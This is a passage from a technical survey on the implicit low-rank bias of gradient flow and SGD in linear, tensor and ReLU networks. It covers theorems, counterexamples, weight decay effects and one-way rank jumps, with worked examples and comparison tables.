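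Two obstacles block the later steps. The first is the direction in which the flow arrives at the next saddle, the same difficulty that Li, Luo and Lyu met. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this obstacle but change the algorithm. The second arises only for three or more layers. At zero, all derivatives of the loss below order $L$ vanish, but at the rank-1 saddle the second derivative is positive in some directions. The flow has to escape through the directions where it is zero, which makes the local analysis harder.

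The table compares the four matrix theorems, all of which concern gradient flow.

| | Razin and Cohen | Li, Luo and Lyu, depth 2 | Li, Luo and Lyu, depth 3 or more | Jacot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | linear, any depth from 2 | $UU^\top$, full width | linear, symmetric product | linear, any depth from 2, equal hidden widths |
| Loss and data | square loss, three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix | smooth convex $f$ with an eigenvalue gap at zero | same, top eigenvalue also largest in size | convex, unique largest singular value at zero |
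| Start | balanced, positive determinant, any size | vanishing, overlapping the top eigenvector | $\alpha I$, vanishing | Gaussian, vanishing |
| Low rank | end-to-end matrix, in the limit of zero loss | $UU^\top$ | end-to-end matrix | every layer |
| Does training reach a solution? | proved for depth 2 from $\alpha I$ | yes, if the rank-1 path ends at one | comes within order $\alpha$, if the rank-1 path ends at one | no claim beyond the first path |

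Jacot and colleagues also asked how small the initial weights must be in a wide network. If the weights have variance $w^{-\gamma}$ at width $w$, they start close to a global minimum when $\gamma<1$ and close to the saddle at zero when $\gamma>1$. When $\gamma<1$, a wide network trains much like a single matrix, with no preference for low rank. They tested this on a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 with 20% of its entries observed. Large initial weights gave nearly full-rank solutions whose test error was no better than that of predicting zero everywhere, while small ones brought the test error close to zero. The usual variance of $1/w$ is exactly on the boundary between the two cases, where the constant multiplying $1/w$ matters a great deal. The theory therefore does not predict strong low-rank bias for every network with standard initial weights.

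Later work has proved the whole sequence in more restricted models. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) covers regression with two-layer diagonal networks. As the initialisation shrinks to zero, the gradient flow path becomes a series of jumps between saddles. Each saddle minimises the loss under a constraint on which coordinates are nonzero, and an algorithm similar to a standard one for sparse regression computes every saddle and jump time. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) covers a fully observed matrix with distinct nonzero singular values. It determines how small a spectral initialisation must be for gradient flow to pass within a chosen error of each best rank-$k$ approximation in turn.

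Work on nonlinear networks has so far focused on the first escape. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) examines the low-rank bias at this stage in deep ReLU networks. Rawal and DeWeese's *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) treats networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, one output and the square loss. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at scale 1, the escape time is of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$ and $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. This matches the law for linear networks, except that only the layers with small weights count towards the depth.

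They also found that when the target contains several features, the network learns them all together as it leaves zero, in proportions that the data fix in advance, rather than one by one. This agrees with the linear theory, because the gradient at zero for a single output is one vector and so has one nonzero singular value. The step-by-step increase in rank seen in matrix completion depends on having several outputs.

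### Tensor factorisations

A tensor of order $N$ is an array with $N$ indices, and its rank is the smallest number of outer products of $N$ vectors that add up to it. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, studied gradient flow on a sum of $R$ such products,

$$\mathcal W=\sum_{r=1}^R w_r^1\otimes\cdots\otimes w_r^N ,$$

with $R$ large enough to express any tensor. This is a nonlinear network with two layers. It takes $N$ discrete inputs, each hidden unit looks up one number per input and multiplies them, and the output layer adds the results.

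If the $N$ vectors within each component start with equal norms, they keep equal norms, and the size $c_r$ of component $r$ follows

$$\dot c_r=N\gamma_r\,c_r^{\,2-2/N},$$

where $\gamma_r$ measures how well the component's direction matches the negative gradient. This is the singular value equation with the order of the tensor in place of the depth of the network.

The low-rank theorem follows the strategy of Li, Luo and Lyu but needs stronger assumptions. The loss must be the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with the threshold between them set so that the gradient is constant when the tensor is near zero. One component must also start sufficiently larger than all the others and point in a direction that lowers the loss. Under these assumptions, as the initialization shrinks, the tensor stays close to a path of rank-1 tensors for as long as desired.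 It converges to a rank-1 solution if all such paths do so uniformly.

Experiments with the square loss went beyond what the theorem proved. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 components to complete a 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 tensor of rank 5 from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. When the random initial values were small enough, only five components grew noticeably, one after another, and the result was close to the true tensor. With fewer observed entries, training produced tensors of lower rank than the true one.

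*Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) extends the growth equation to deep convolutional networks with products as their nonlinearity. These networks have a different notion of rank, which follows the hierarchy of the layers. Razin links low rank in this sense to weak dependence between distant parts of the input, and uses this to design an explicit penalty that improves convolutional networks on tasks with long-range interactions.

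## Two-layer ReLU regression, where rank need not fall (2021–2022)

Every example influences all the weights in a linear network, but in a ReLU network an example $x$ influences a hidden neuron with weights $w$ only while the neuron is active on it, meaning that $w^\top x>0$. Neurons can switch on and off for different examples during training, so the solution depends on the training path as well as the data. As a result, gradient flow need not produce low-rank weights in regression with the square loss.

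### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied the smallest case, a single neuron $\sigma(w^\top x)$ with gradient flow starting at $w=0$. They set the derivative of the ReLU at zero to 1, because otherwise the flow would never leave its starting point. With a strictly increasing activation such as leaky ReLU, a flow that reaches zero loss ends at the solution closest to the start, as in linear regression. With ReLU it may end elsewhere. Their example has three inputs,

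$$x_1=(3,-1,0),\qquad x_2=(4,2,0),\qquad x_3=(0,\gamma,\gamma),$$

with labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights $(5,-1,s)$ fit all three for every $s\le1$, and their norm is smallest at $s=0$. The flow ends at $s=0$ if $\gamma=0$, but between $-0.22$ and $-0.20$ if $\gamma=5$.

The third input, $x_3$, causes the difference. At first the other two inputs push $w$ along $16x_1+18x_2=(120,20,0)$, so the second coordinate of $w$ becomes positive and the neuron becomes active on $x_3$, whose target is zero. Correcting this error lowers the third coordinate. Later the second coordinate falls towards $-1$, the neuron becomes inactive on $x_3$, and the third coordinate stops changing.

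Suppose that gradient flow always minimised some function $R(w)$ among the zero-loss solutions. The endpoints for different values of $\gamma$ fit each other's data, so $R$ must have the same value at each of them. Rotating or rescaling the data moves the endpoints in the same way, and Vardi and Shamir used this to show that, in three or more dimensions, $R$ must be constant on all nonzero vectors.

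Norm minimisation still approximately describes the outcome. Because the ReLU is non-decreasing, the distance from gradient flow to any zero-loss solution $w^*$ never increases, so a flow that starts at zero satisfies $\|w(\infty)-w^*\|\le\|w^*\|$. If the flow reaches zero loss, the norm of its solution is at most twice the minimum. In the example with $\gamma=5$, it exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%.

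Vardi and Shamir extended the negative result to a network with one hidden neuron, $v\,\sigma(w^\top x)$, starting close to zero. Du and colleagues had shown that such a start leads to $|v|=\|w\|$. Vardi and Shamir proved that, among weights with this property, $R$ must again be constant away from zero. The proof assumes that the flow converges as it did in their numerical experiments.

These results do not rule out a bias towards low rank. The weights of a single neuron form one row, so their rank is at most 1 regardless of training. The theorem excludes only a function that the flow minimises on every data set, so training could still reduce rank on most data sets.

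### Two inputs, two neurons and two outputs

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, tested directly whether training minimises the rank of the weight matrices. Their network is $f(x)=V\sigma(Wx)$, where $V$ and $W$ are $2\times2$ matrices, and it is trained by gradient flow on the square loss. The data are two unit-length inputs, at an angle $\varphi$ between 90° and 180°, and two linearly independent unit-length targets. The inputs are the columns of a matrix $X$, and the targets are the columns of $Y$. An exact fit satisfies $Y=V\sigma(WX)$. Since $Y$ has rank 2, $V$ must also have rank 2, so only the first layer, $W$, can have low rank.

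A first layer of rank 1 can fit the data if its two neurons point in opposite directions, $w_1=x_1-x_2$ and $w_2=-w_1$. Then

$$w_1^\top x_1=1-\cos\varphi>0,\qquad w_1^\top x_2=\cos\varphi-1<0,$$

so each neuron is active on exactly one input. The hidden outputs are $\sigma(WX)=(1-\cos\varphi)I$, and $V=Y/(1-\cos\varphi)$ gives zero loss. The same construction works for any two inputs that point in different directions.

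Gradient flow from a small initialisation never reaches this solution. To see why, let $\varphi=120°$, with $x_1$ at 0° and $x_2$ at 120°. A neuron's direction determines which inputs can move it.

| Direction of $w$ | Active on | Gradient flow moves $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30° to 90° | both inputs | along a combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| −90° to 30° | $x_1$ only | along $x_1$ |
| 90° to 210° | $x_2$ only | along $x_2$ |
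| 210° to 270° | neither | not at all |

A neuron that is inactive on both inputs contributes a row of zeros to $\sigma(WX)$, and the remaining row cannot produce two independent targets. Two neurons with the same direction also fail, because their rows are proportional. An exact fit with a rank-1 $W$ therefore needs two neurons 180° apart, one active only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$.

The neuron that ends up active only on $x_1$ either started in the region where only that input is active or crossed into it, at the 30° border, from the region where both inputs are active. From then on it moves only along $x_1$. It must grow, because it has to produce the first target alone. If all the initial weight vectors are shorter than ½, the conservation law between layers implies that its final length is at least $\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$. Growth along $x_1$ turns the neuron towards 0°, so its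 final direction lies between 30° and $-\delta$, where $\sin\delta\le\|w(0)\|/0.87$. By symmetry, the other neuron ends between 90° and $120°+\delta$.

The angle between them is therefore at most $120°+2\delta$. It can reach 180° only if $\delta$ is at least 30°, which requires an initial length of about 0.43 or more. In general, Timor and colleagues proved that $W$ has rank 2 whenever the flow reaches zero loss from a start with

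$$\|w_i(0)\|<\min\left\{\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2}\right\},\qquad \|v_i(0)\|<\tfrac12 .$$

This theorem does not require the initial weights to tend to zero, unlike most low-rank theorems for linear networks with the square loss.

For orthogonal targets, the rank-2 solution also has the smaller norm. Setting $w_i=x_i$ and $v_i=y_i$ fits the data with a squared parameter norm of 4. With a rank-1 first layer, the squared norm is at least $4/\sin(\varphi/2)$, or about 4.62 when $\varphi=120°$.

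### How often it happens and how far from rank one

The theorem assumes that training reaches zero loss. A second theorem removes this assumption for some starts. The second layer starts at zero, and the two neurons start in independent, uniformly random directions with sufficiently small lengths. Each starts in the region for $x_1$ alone with probability $\varphi/2\pi$ (with $\varphi$ in radians), and in the region for $x_2$ alone with the same probability. One neuron lands in each region with probability

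$$2\left(\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right)^2,$$

which is about 0.22 at 120°. In that case each neuron grows along its own input and never leaves its region, and the flow converges to an exact fit of rank 2. At 120°, about 53% of starts cannot lead to a fit at all, because a neuron is inactive on both inputs or both neurons respond only to the same one. A network with two neurons has none to spare.

Timor and colleagues also proved bounds on the final lengths of the neurons and the angle between them. These bounds show that $W$ stays away from every rank-1 matrix, by a distance that depends on the data. When each neuron starts in its own region and the initial weights are tiny, the rows of $W$ end up almost equal to the inputs, so $W$ has a stable rank of about $2/(1+|\cos\varphi|)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. This is 1.33 at 120° but only 1.01 at 170°. When the inputs point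 in nearly opposite directions, $W$ still has rank 2 but is close to rank 1 by any smooth measure.

Their experiment used inputs proportional to $(1,0.99)$ and $(-1,0.99)$, which are about 90.6° apart, and the two standard basis vectors as targets. All weight vectors started with length $10^{-4}$, and gradient descent took three million steps of size $10^{-4}$. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a loss below $10^{-4}$, and in all 79 the stable ranks of both layers were well above 1. This is evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds without its assumption that the second layer starts at zero. But for inputs this close to perpendicular, the formula above gives a stable rank of 1.98, almost the maximum, so the experiment provides little evidence about wider angles.

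### How far the 2 × 2 case carries

This counterexample refutes the claim that gradient flow on ReLU networks always finds the lowest rank. It covers a large set of inputs, since two random directions in the plane are more than 90° apart half the time. The same paper's positive results, covered in the next section, concern deeper networks with small weight norms.

Timor and colleagues chose two outputs because linear networks with several outputs tend towards low rank. On these data, however, a linear network fits exactly only if $VW = YX^{-1}$, which has rank 2, so both layers must have rank 2. A rank-1 first layer can fit the data only because of the ReLU. The example therefore shows that gradient flow misses a low-rank solution that a linear network could not represent. It does not show that adding a ReLU removes a bias the linear network would have had on the same data.

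The size of the matrix also matters, because in a 2 × 2 matrix any rank above 1 is full rank. If a network with 100 hidden neurons ended with all of them along two directions, its first layer would also have rank 2, but most people would call that low. The result may also depend on the activation. In classification experiments, *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) found that training stayed closer to a low-dimensional subspace with smooth activations than with ReLU and its variants.

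### Orthogonal inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, found a wider network that does end with two directions. It has one output, $m$ hidden neurons and $n$ orthogonal inputs of unit length. The initial weights are small and balanced, with $|v_j|=\|w_j\|$ for every neuron. At least one neuron with a positive outgoing weight must be active on every positively labelled example, and at least one with a negative outgoing weight must be active on every negatively labelled example.

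While the network's output is still negligible, these neurons turn towards the label-weighted sums of their examples,

$$D_+=\frac1n\sum_{y_k>0}y_kx_k,\qquad D_-=\frac1n\sum_{y_k<0}y_kx_k ,$$

with positive neurons aligning with $D_+$ and negative ones with $-D_-$. The positive neurons then grow together. The sum $u$ of their squared lengths follows

$$\dot u\approx\frac2n\,u\,\big(n\|D_+\|-u\big),$$

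which is the same S-shaped curve as for a singular value in a two-layer linear network. The group with the larger sum grows first and fits its labels, after which the network waits near a saddle until the other group has grown. In an experiment with two examples and 60 neurons, gradient descent left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

Boursier and colleagues proved that the flow reaches zero loss and that, as the initial scale tends to zero, its limit has the smallest possible parameter norm. Every nonzero neuron in this limit points along $D_+$ or $-D_-$. So if both label signs occur, the first layer has rank 2, however many neurons share each direction.

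Rank 2 is low for a wide network, but it is not the minimum. For 64 orthonormal inputs, 36 labelled $+1$ and 28 labelled $-1$, three exact fits with all neurons balanced compare as follows.

| Exact fit | Rank of first layer | Half the squared parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | 64 | 64 |
| Linear function, from two opposite neurons | 1 | 16 |
| One neuron per label sign | 2 | $\sqrt{36}+\sqrt{28}\approx11.3$ |

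Gradient flow is biased towards the last fit over the linear one, just as it was biased towards rank 2 in the 2 × 2 case. Here "simple" means small norm, and low rank follows because one direction can fit every example of the same sign. With two outputs and independent targets, the examples cannot share a direction in this way.

The condition on the initialisation is very strict. In this example, only about one in 137 billion random neurons has a positive outgoing weight and is active on all 36 positive examples.

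### Narrower networks and high-dimensional inputs

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, replaced this exponential width with one that grows like $\log n$. For 1,000 examples, a few dozen neurons are enough to fit the data with high probability. In the limit of vanishing initialisation, the neurons grow one at a time. Each neuron fits all the remaining examples that match its sign and on which it was active at the start, which are about half of the remaining examples with that sign. It then stops moving. The neurons fit separate groups of orthogonal examples, so their directions are orthogonal, and each new neuron raises the rank of the first layer by exactly one. The paper proves the whole sequence of saddles for a ReLU network, while earlier work had mostly covered the escape from the first saddle.

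The rank at the end is the number of active neurons, which is roughly of order $\log n$. The norm is also small, though not minimal. Suppose that all labels are $\pm1$ and each neuron takes exactly half of the remaining examples with its sign. A neuron that fits $k$ examples adds $\sqrt k$ to the half squared norm, so the total for $n_+$ positive examples is about

$$\sqrt{n_+}\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt2}+\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\sqrt2}+\dots\right)\approx2.4\sqrt{n_+},$$

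compared with a minimum of $\sqrt{n_+}$. For random starts, Town and colleagues proved an upper bound of five times the minimum, with high probability.

Exactly orthogonal inputs are rare, but random inputs in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied this case for one or two neurons with fixed outgoing weights. They used gradient descent with finite steps from a small initialisation at which every neuron is active on every example. With two neurons of opposite sign, one fits the positive labels and the other the negative ones. For inputs with equal variance in all $d$ directions, the distance from the learned solution to the minimum-norm solution is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. The minimum-norm solution has a length of the same order if both signs are common, so the relative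 gap does not vanish as $d$ grows, although Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close. With at most two neurons, the result concerns norm and gives almost no information about rank.

### When training does find rank one

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, found a case in which training leads to low rank but not to minimum norm, although Boursier and colleagues believed that the minimum-norm rule would hold beyond orthogonal data. A single "teacher" neuron generates the labels, and every input lies within 45° of its direction. From a small balanced start, the neurons that have positive outgoing weights and are active on some example gather into one bundle, which then grows and turns towards the teacher without splitting. The loss tends to zero, and as the initial scale vanishes, the first layer tends to rank 1.

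For some arrangements of the inputs, however, an exact fit of rank 2 has a smaller norm than any fit of rank 1. Chistikov and colleagues determined exactly when this happens, and gradient flow still converges to rank 1 in those cases. In the orthogonal example, it converged to a fit with a smaller norm rather than one with a lower rank, so neither norm nor rank alone predicts the outcome of two-layer ReLU regression.

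The activation regions give a better explanation, and Gaussian inputs show it most clearly. Let the target be linear, $y=\beta\,\theta_*^\top x$, with $\|\theta_*\|=1$ and $\beta>0$. While the network's output is negligible, the pull on a neuron is proportional to the average of $(\theta_*^\top x)x$ over the half-space where the neuron is active. This expression is the same at $x$ and $-x$, so every half-space contributes exactly half of the full average:

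$$\mathbb E\big[(\theta_*^\top x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{w^\top x>0\}\big]=\tfrac12\theta_* .$$

The gradient for every neuron therefore lies along the same line, whatever the neuron's direction. But in the 2 × 2 problem, the gradient depends on different inputs for neurons in different regions.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved this for stochastic gradient descent on both layers, using one example per step from a fixed sample. From a sufficiently small start, every neuron comes close to $\theta_*$ or $-\theta_*$ and stays there until the network fits the target. The first layer is then nearly rank 1.

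The data do not require this, because with four or more neurons, pairs of opposite neurons can point elsewhere and still add up to the target. For example, if $\theta_*=(1,0)$ and $\beta=1$, pairs along $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ give an exact fit of rank 2, with a squared parameter norm about 41% larger than that of the aligned fit. Low rank and small norm go together in this problem, but the number of active neurons does not fall. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that every neuron stays nonzero and that the initial weights determine its share of the final function.

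The table lists the conditions for each result. All of them use the square loss, and the rank is that of the first layer.

| Result | Data | Start and training | Zero loss? | Rank | Norm | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor and colleagues | two inputs over 90° apart, independent targets in the plane | small; gradient flow | assumed, or proved with probability at least $2(\varphi/2\pi)^2$ | 2, though 1 is possible | no general claim | both |
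| Boursier and colleagues | orthogonal inputs, one output | small, balanced, very wide; gradient flow | proved | 2 with both label signs | minimal | possibly many |
| Town and colleagues | orthogonal inputs, one output | vanishing, balanced, width at least of order $\log n$; gradient flow | proved with high probability | number of active neurons | within a constant factor of minimal | few |
| Lai and colleagues, two neurons | random high-dimensional inputs, one output | small, active on all examples; gradient descent on the first layer | proved with high probability | at most 2 by design | near minimal in absolute distance | both |
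| Chistikov and colleagues | inputs within 45° of a teacher neuron | vanishing, balanced; gradient flow | proved | 1 | not always minimal | possibly many |
| Tsikouras and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, linear target | small; stochastic gradient descent on both layers | error as small as desired, in finite time | close to 1 | no claim about the exact minimum | all |

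## Small weight norm and low rank in deep ReLU networks (from 2022)

Timor and colleagues' counterexample has two layers. In the same paper, they prove two theorems showing that in much deeper ReLU networks, the weights of smallest norm that fit the data have low rank on average. The theorems describe an optimum and do not analyse gradient flow, so applying them to a trained network requires a separate reason to expect small weights, such as margin maximisation or weight decay.

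### Why extra depth lowers the rank

Suppose a ReLU network with one output, depth $k\ge2$ and width at least 2 fits the data, and each of its layers has Frobenius norm at most $B$. Now take a deeper network, of depth $k'>k$ and at least the same width, and let $W_1,\dots,W_{k'}$ be the weights of smallest total norm that fit the same data. For regression, the first theorem assumes that no label is negative and that some input of length at most 1 has a label of at least 1. Then

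$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_F}\;\ge\;\left(\frac1B\right)^{k/k'} .$$

The ratio in the sum is one over the square root of the stable rank, so it equals 1 only for a rank-one layer.

The proof extends the shallow network to depth $k'$ by adding $k'-k$ layers of one neuron each. These layers can pass on the network's output through their ReLUs because it is a single non-negative number. The proof then multiplies each original layer by $B^{-(k'-k)/k'}$ and gives each new layer the weight $B^{k/k'}$. These factors cancel in the output, and every layer now has norm at most $B^{k/k'}$. The minimum-norm network has no larger total norm than this one, and its layers all have the same norm, because otherwise rescaling them would reduce the total. Each of its layers therefore has norm at most $B^{k/k'}$.

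The network maps an input of length at most 1 to an output of at least 1, so the product of the spectral norms is at least 1, and so is their average. Dividing this average by the common Frobenius norm gives the theorem.

For $k=2$, $B=4$ and $k'=20$, the padding reduces the norm of each of the two original layers from 4 to 1.15 and gives each of the 18 new layers a weight of 1.15. The average ratio in the minimum-norm network is therefore at least $1/1.15\approx0.87$.

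In classification, the minimum-norm network must reach margin 1 on every example, and its output can be negative. A single ReLU neuron would erase negative values, so the padding needs two neurons per layer, one for the positive part of the output and one for the negative part. The bound becomes

$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_F}\;\ge\;\frac1{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{B}\right)^{k/k'}\sqrt{\frac{k'}{k'+1}} ,$$

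which is about 0.62 in the same example and approaches $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ as the depth grows. That limit corresponds to a stable rank of 2.

A rank-one layer can also preserve both positive and negative parts. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$, followed by a ReLU, leaves the pair of parts unchanged. However, its Frobenius norm is 2, while the identity matrix has the same effect with norm $\sqrt2$, so a small norm favours rank 2 over rank 1 in these padding layers.

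The table shows how the bounds depend on $B$ and on the depth of the larger network, for a shallow network with two layers.

| $B$ | $k'$ | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The bounds do not depend on width, so they hold for very wide networks too. The difficulty of the data affects the bounds through $B$, because a shallow network needs larger weights to fit a more complicated function.

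### The gap between the optimum and training

Both theorems concern global optima. In classification, gradient flow is only proven to reach a KKT point, which may not be a global optimum. For the square loss, no general theorem shows that gradient flow on ReLU networks minimises the norm. Timor and colleagues cite weight decay as the reason to expect small weights in that setting.

The bounds also concern an average over layers, so they don't identify which layers have low rank. With an average of 0.87 over twenty layers, two layers could have a stable rank of 100 if the others had rank one, and with an average of 0.62, eight could.

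### Linear layers at the end of a ReLU network

*Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) gives a result about training itself, for networks that have no biases, have one output and end in several linear layers. The earlier layers can be ReLU layers in almost any arrangement, including convolutions and skip connections.

The loss depends on the final linear layers only through their product, whatever the earlier layers compute, so neighbouring layers in this block obey the full conservation law. Ji and Telgarsky's argument for deep linear classifiers therefore applies to this block. The difference between each layer's squared Frobenius norm and its squared top singular value stays bounded, and if the norms diverge, the normalised layers approach rank one and align.

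For fully connected ReLU networks, Le and Jegelka derive this under four conditions:

- The loss is logistic and the data are linearly separable.
- Training follows gradient flow.
- The initial loss is below a threshold. They state it for the average loss, but the theorem on convergence in direction that they rely on requires the total loss to be below $\ln2$.
- The limit direction of the weights has no zero entries.

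The last condition ensures that each weight's sign eventually stops changing, so Le and Jegelka can differentiate through the ReLU part of the network. The condition is restrictive because a neuron that stops growing while the others diverge has only zeros in the limit direction, as in Vardi and colleagues' example where one neuron stays inactive.

The general theorem allows other differentiable losses, including the square loss, but the rank-one conclusion still requires the weight norms to diverge. With the square loss the weights normally settle at finite values, so a bound on the part outside the top singular value is informative only if the initial weights were small.

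The theorem weakens when the final block contains linear residual or convolutional layers. Each residual block between a layer and the output multiplies the bound on that layer's stable rank by 8, so two blocks allow a stable rank of up to 64. Le and Jegelka suggest that this explains why the dense layers of AlexNet did not reach rank one in the 2018 experiment. However, their theorem assumes a network with one output, and the AlexNet in that experiment had ten.

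The result does not extend backwards through a ReLU. If two neurons in the same layer are active on exactly the same examples throughout training, the difference between the inner product of their incoming weights and the inner product of their outgoing weights stays constant. This difference generally changes when their activation patterns differ, and without conservation of these off-diagonal quantities, the argument does not show that low rank in one layer implies low rank in the layer before it.

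### What weight decay penalises in a linear network

Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights, so its effect on rank is not implicit bias in the strict sense. Linear networks show most clearly why it should lower the rank. Suppose the objective is the loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, where $\theta$ contains all the weights. Many choices of layers give the same end-to-end matrix $A$, and the penalty favours those with the smallest $\|\theta\|^2$. For $L$ layers, this minimum is $L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}$, the same sum as for linear classifiers with several outputs, and balanced layers attain it.

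To see that no other choice costs less, apply the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and then Hölder's inequality for singular values:

$$\sum_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_F\Big)^{2/L}\ge\;L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}.$$

Minimising the penalised loss over the layers is therefore equivalent to minimising

$$\ell(A)+\lambda L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}$$

over $A$. The sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, which is the quasi-norm $(\sum_i\sigma_i^p)^{1/p}$ with $p=2/L$. As $L$ grows, each nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1 to the sum, so the sum approaches the rank.

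With two layers, the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the nuclear norm. Weight decay therefore favours a small nuclear norm, an effect conjectured in 2017 for small initialisation. Attention layers in transformers also contain two-matrix products, one of the key and query matrices and one of the value and projection matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald study the effect of weight decay on these pairs in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*.

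With three or more layers, the penalty is no longer convex, and the objective can have local minima of different ranks. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, illustrate this with a completion problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\ \varepsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only rank-1 completion is $x=1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.25$, the table compares the value of $L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ at this completion with its smallest value among rank-2 completions near the known entries.

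| Depth $L$ | Cheapest rank-2 completion | Its cost | Cost of the rank-1 completion ($x=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $x=0.25$ | 4.00 | 8.50 |
| 3 | $x\approx0.5$ | 5.93 | 7.87 |
| 4 | $x\approx0.85$ | 7.86 | 8.25 |
| 5 | $x\approx1.3$ | 9.77 | 8.92 |

At depth 2, a small penalty leads to the rank-2 completion. From depth 3 on, the regularised loss also has a local minimum near the rank-1 completion. This is because increasing the second singular value from zero to $\sigma_2$ lowers the loss by at most a multiple of $\sigma_2$ but adds $\lambda L\sigma_2^{2/L}$ to the penalty, and the increase in the penalty is larger when $\sigma_2$ is small. The rank-1 completion has a lower regularised loss than the rank-2 completion only from depth 5 on. Weight decay can thus stabilise a low-rank solution without making it the best one, and gradient descent may still end at a solution of higher rank.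 In Wang and Jacot's experiments, it almost always ended at a higher-rank solution when $\varepsilon$ was small.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

Wang and Jacot proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can leave such high-rank minima and cannot return. Their theorem covers matrix completion with the square loss, weight decay and a linear network of depth at least 3. At each step, SGD draws one observed entry at random, with replacement. For each rank $r$, they define a region of bounded, nearly balanced weights whose rank is approximately $r$ or less. If the steps are small enough, SGD never leaves this region, and for $r\ge1$ it eventually enters the region with probability 1 from any starting point.

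The singular value equation explains why SGD cannot leave. With weight decay, a small singular value follows roughly

$$\dot\sigma=L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}g-2\lambda L\,\sigma ,$$

where $g$ is the pull from the data. The value can grow only if $\sigma^{1-2/L}g>2\lambda$. At depth 2 this condition does not depend on $\sigma$, so a strong enough pull can revive even a tiny singular value. At depth 3 or more, weight decay outweighs any bounded pull once $\sigma$ is small enough.

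SGD needs an unusual run of draws to enter the region. Suppose all the entries it draws over a long period lie in the same $r$ rows of the matrix. The other rows of the last layer then receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. The shrinking takes about $1/(\lambda\eta)$ steps for step size $\eta$, up to logarithmic factors. If $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix, the probability of such a run of length $T$ is at least $(r/d)^T$.

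This guarantee is extremely weak. For a 2 × 2 matrix with $r=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, a run of 50 steps has probability $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. Training usually shuffles the data and visits every entry once per epoch, which rules out long runs. The proof also requires extremely small step sizes, especially at large depth.

Jumps were much more frequent in practice. With these values of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, a three-layer network of width 100 dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot also switched to a much smaller penalty and step size at various times during the run. Training ended at rank 2 if they switched before the jump, but the network recovered the missing entry of the rank-1 completion if they switched after it. At depth 3, the rank-1 completion has a higher penalty than the rank-2 one (see the table above), so SGD did not simply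 find the solution with the lower objective.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within the 5,000 steps before the switch, while all five four-layer networks did. Greater depth therefore seems to make jumps easier, although the step-size condition in the proof suggests the opposite. The noisy phase used stronger weight decay as well as larger steps, so these experiments do not separate the effect of weight decay from that of gradient noise.

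The theorem also implies that SGD eventually reaches rank 1 or less, even if the true matrix has rank 5. Low rank is therefore useful here only if training stops, or lowers the noise and the penalty, at the right time. Wang and Jacot note that SGD is often modelled as gradient descent plus random noise of fixed size, but this model would allow jumps in both directions and so doesn't capture SGD's one-way jumps.

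### Why small batches limit the rank

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general limit on rank, which requires almost no assumptions about the network or the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output, so it has rank at most 1. The gradient for a batch of $b$ examples therefore has rank at most $b$.

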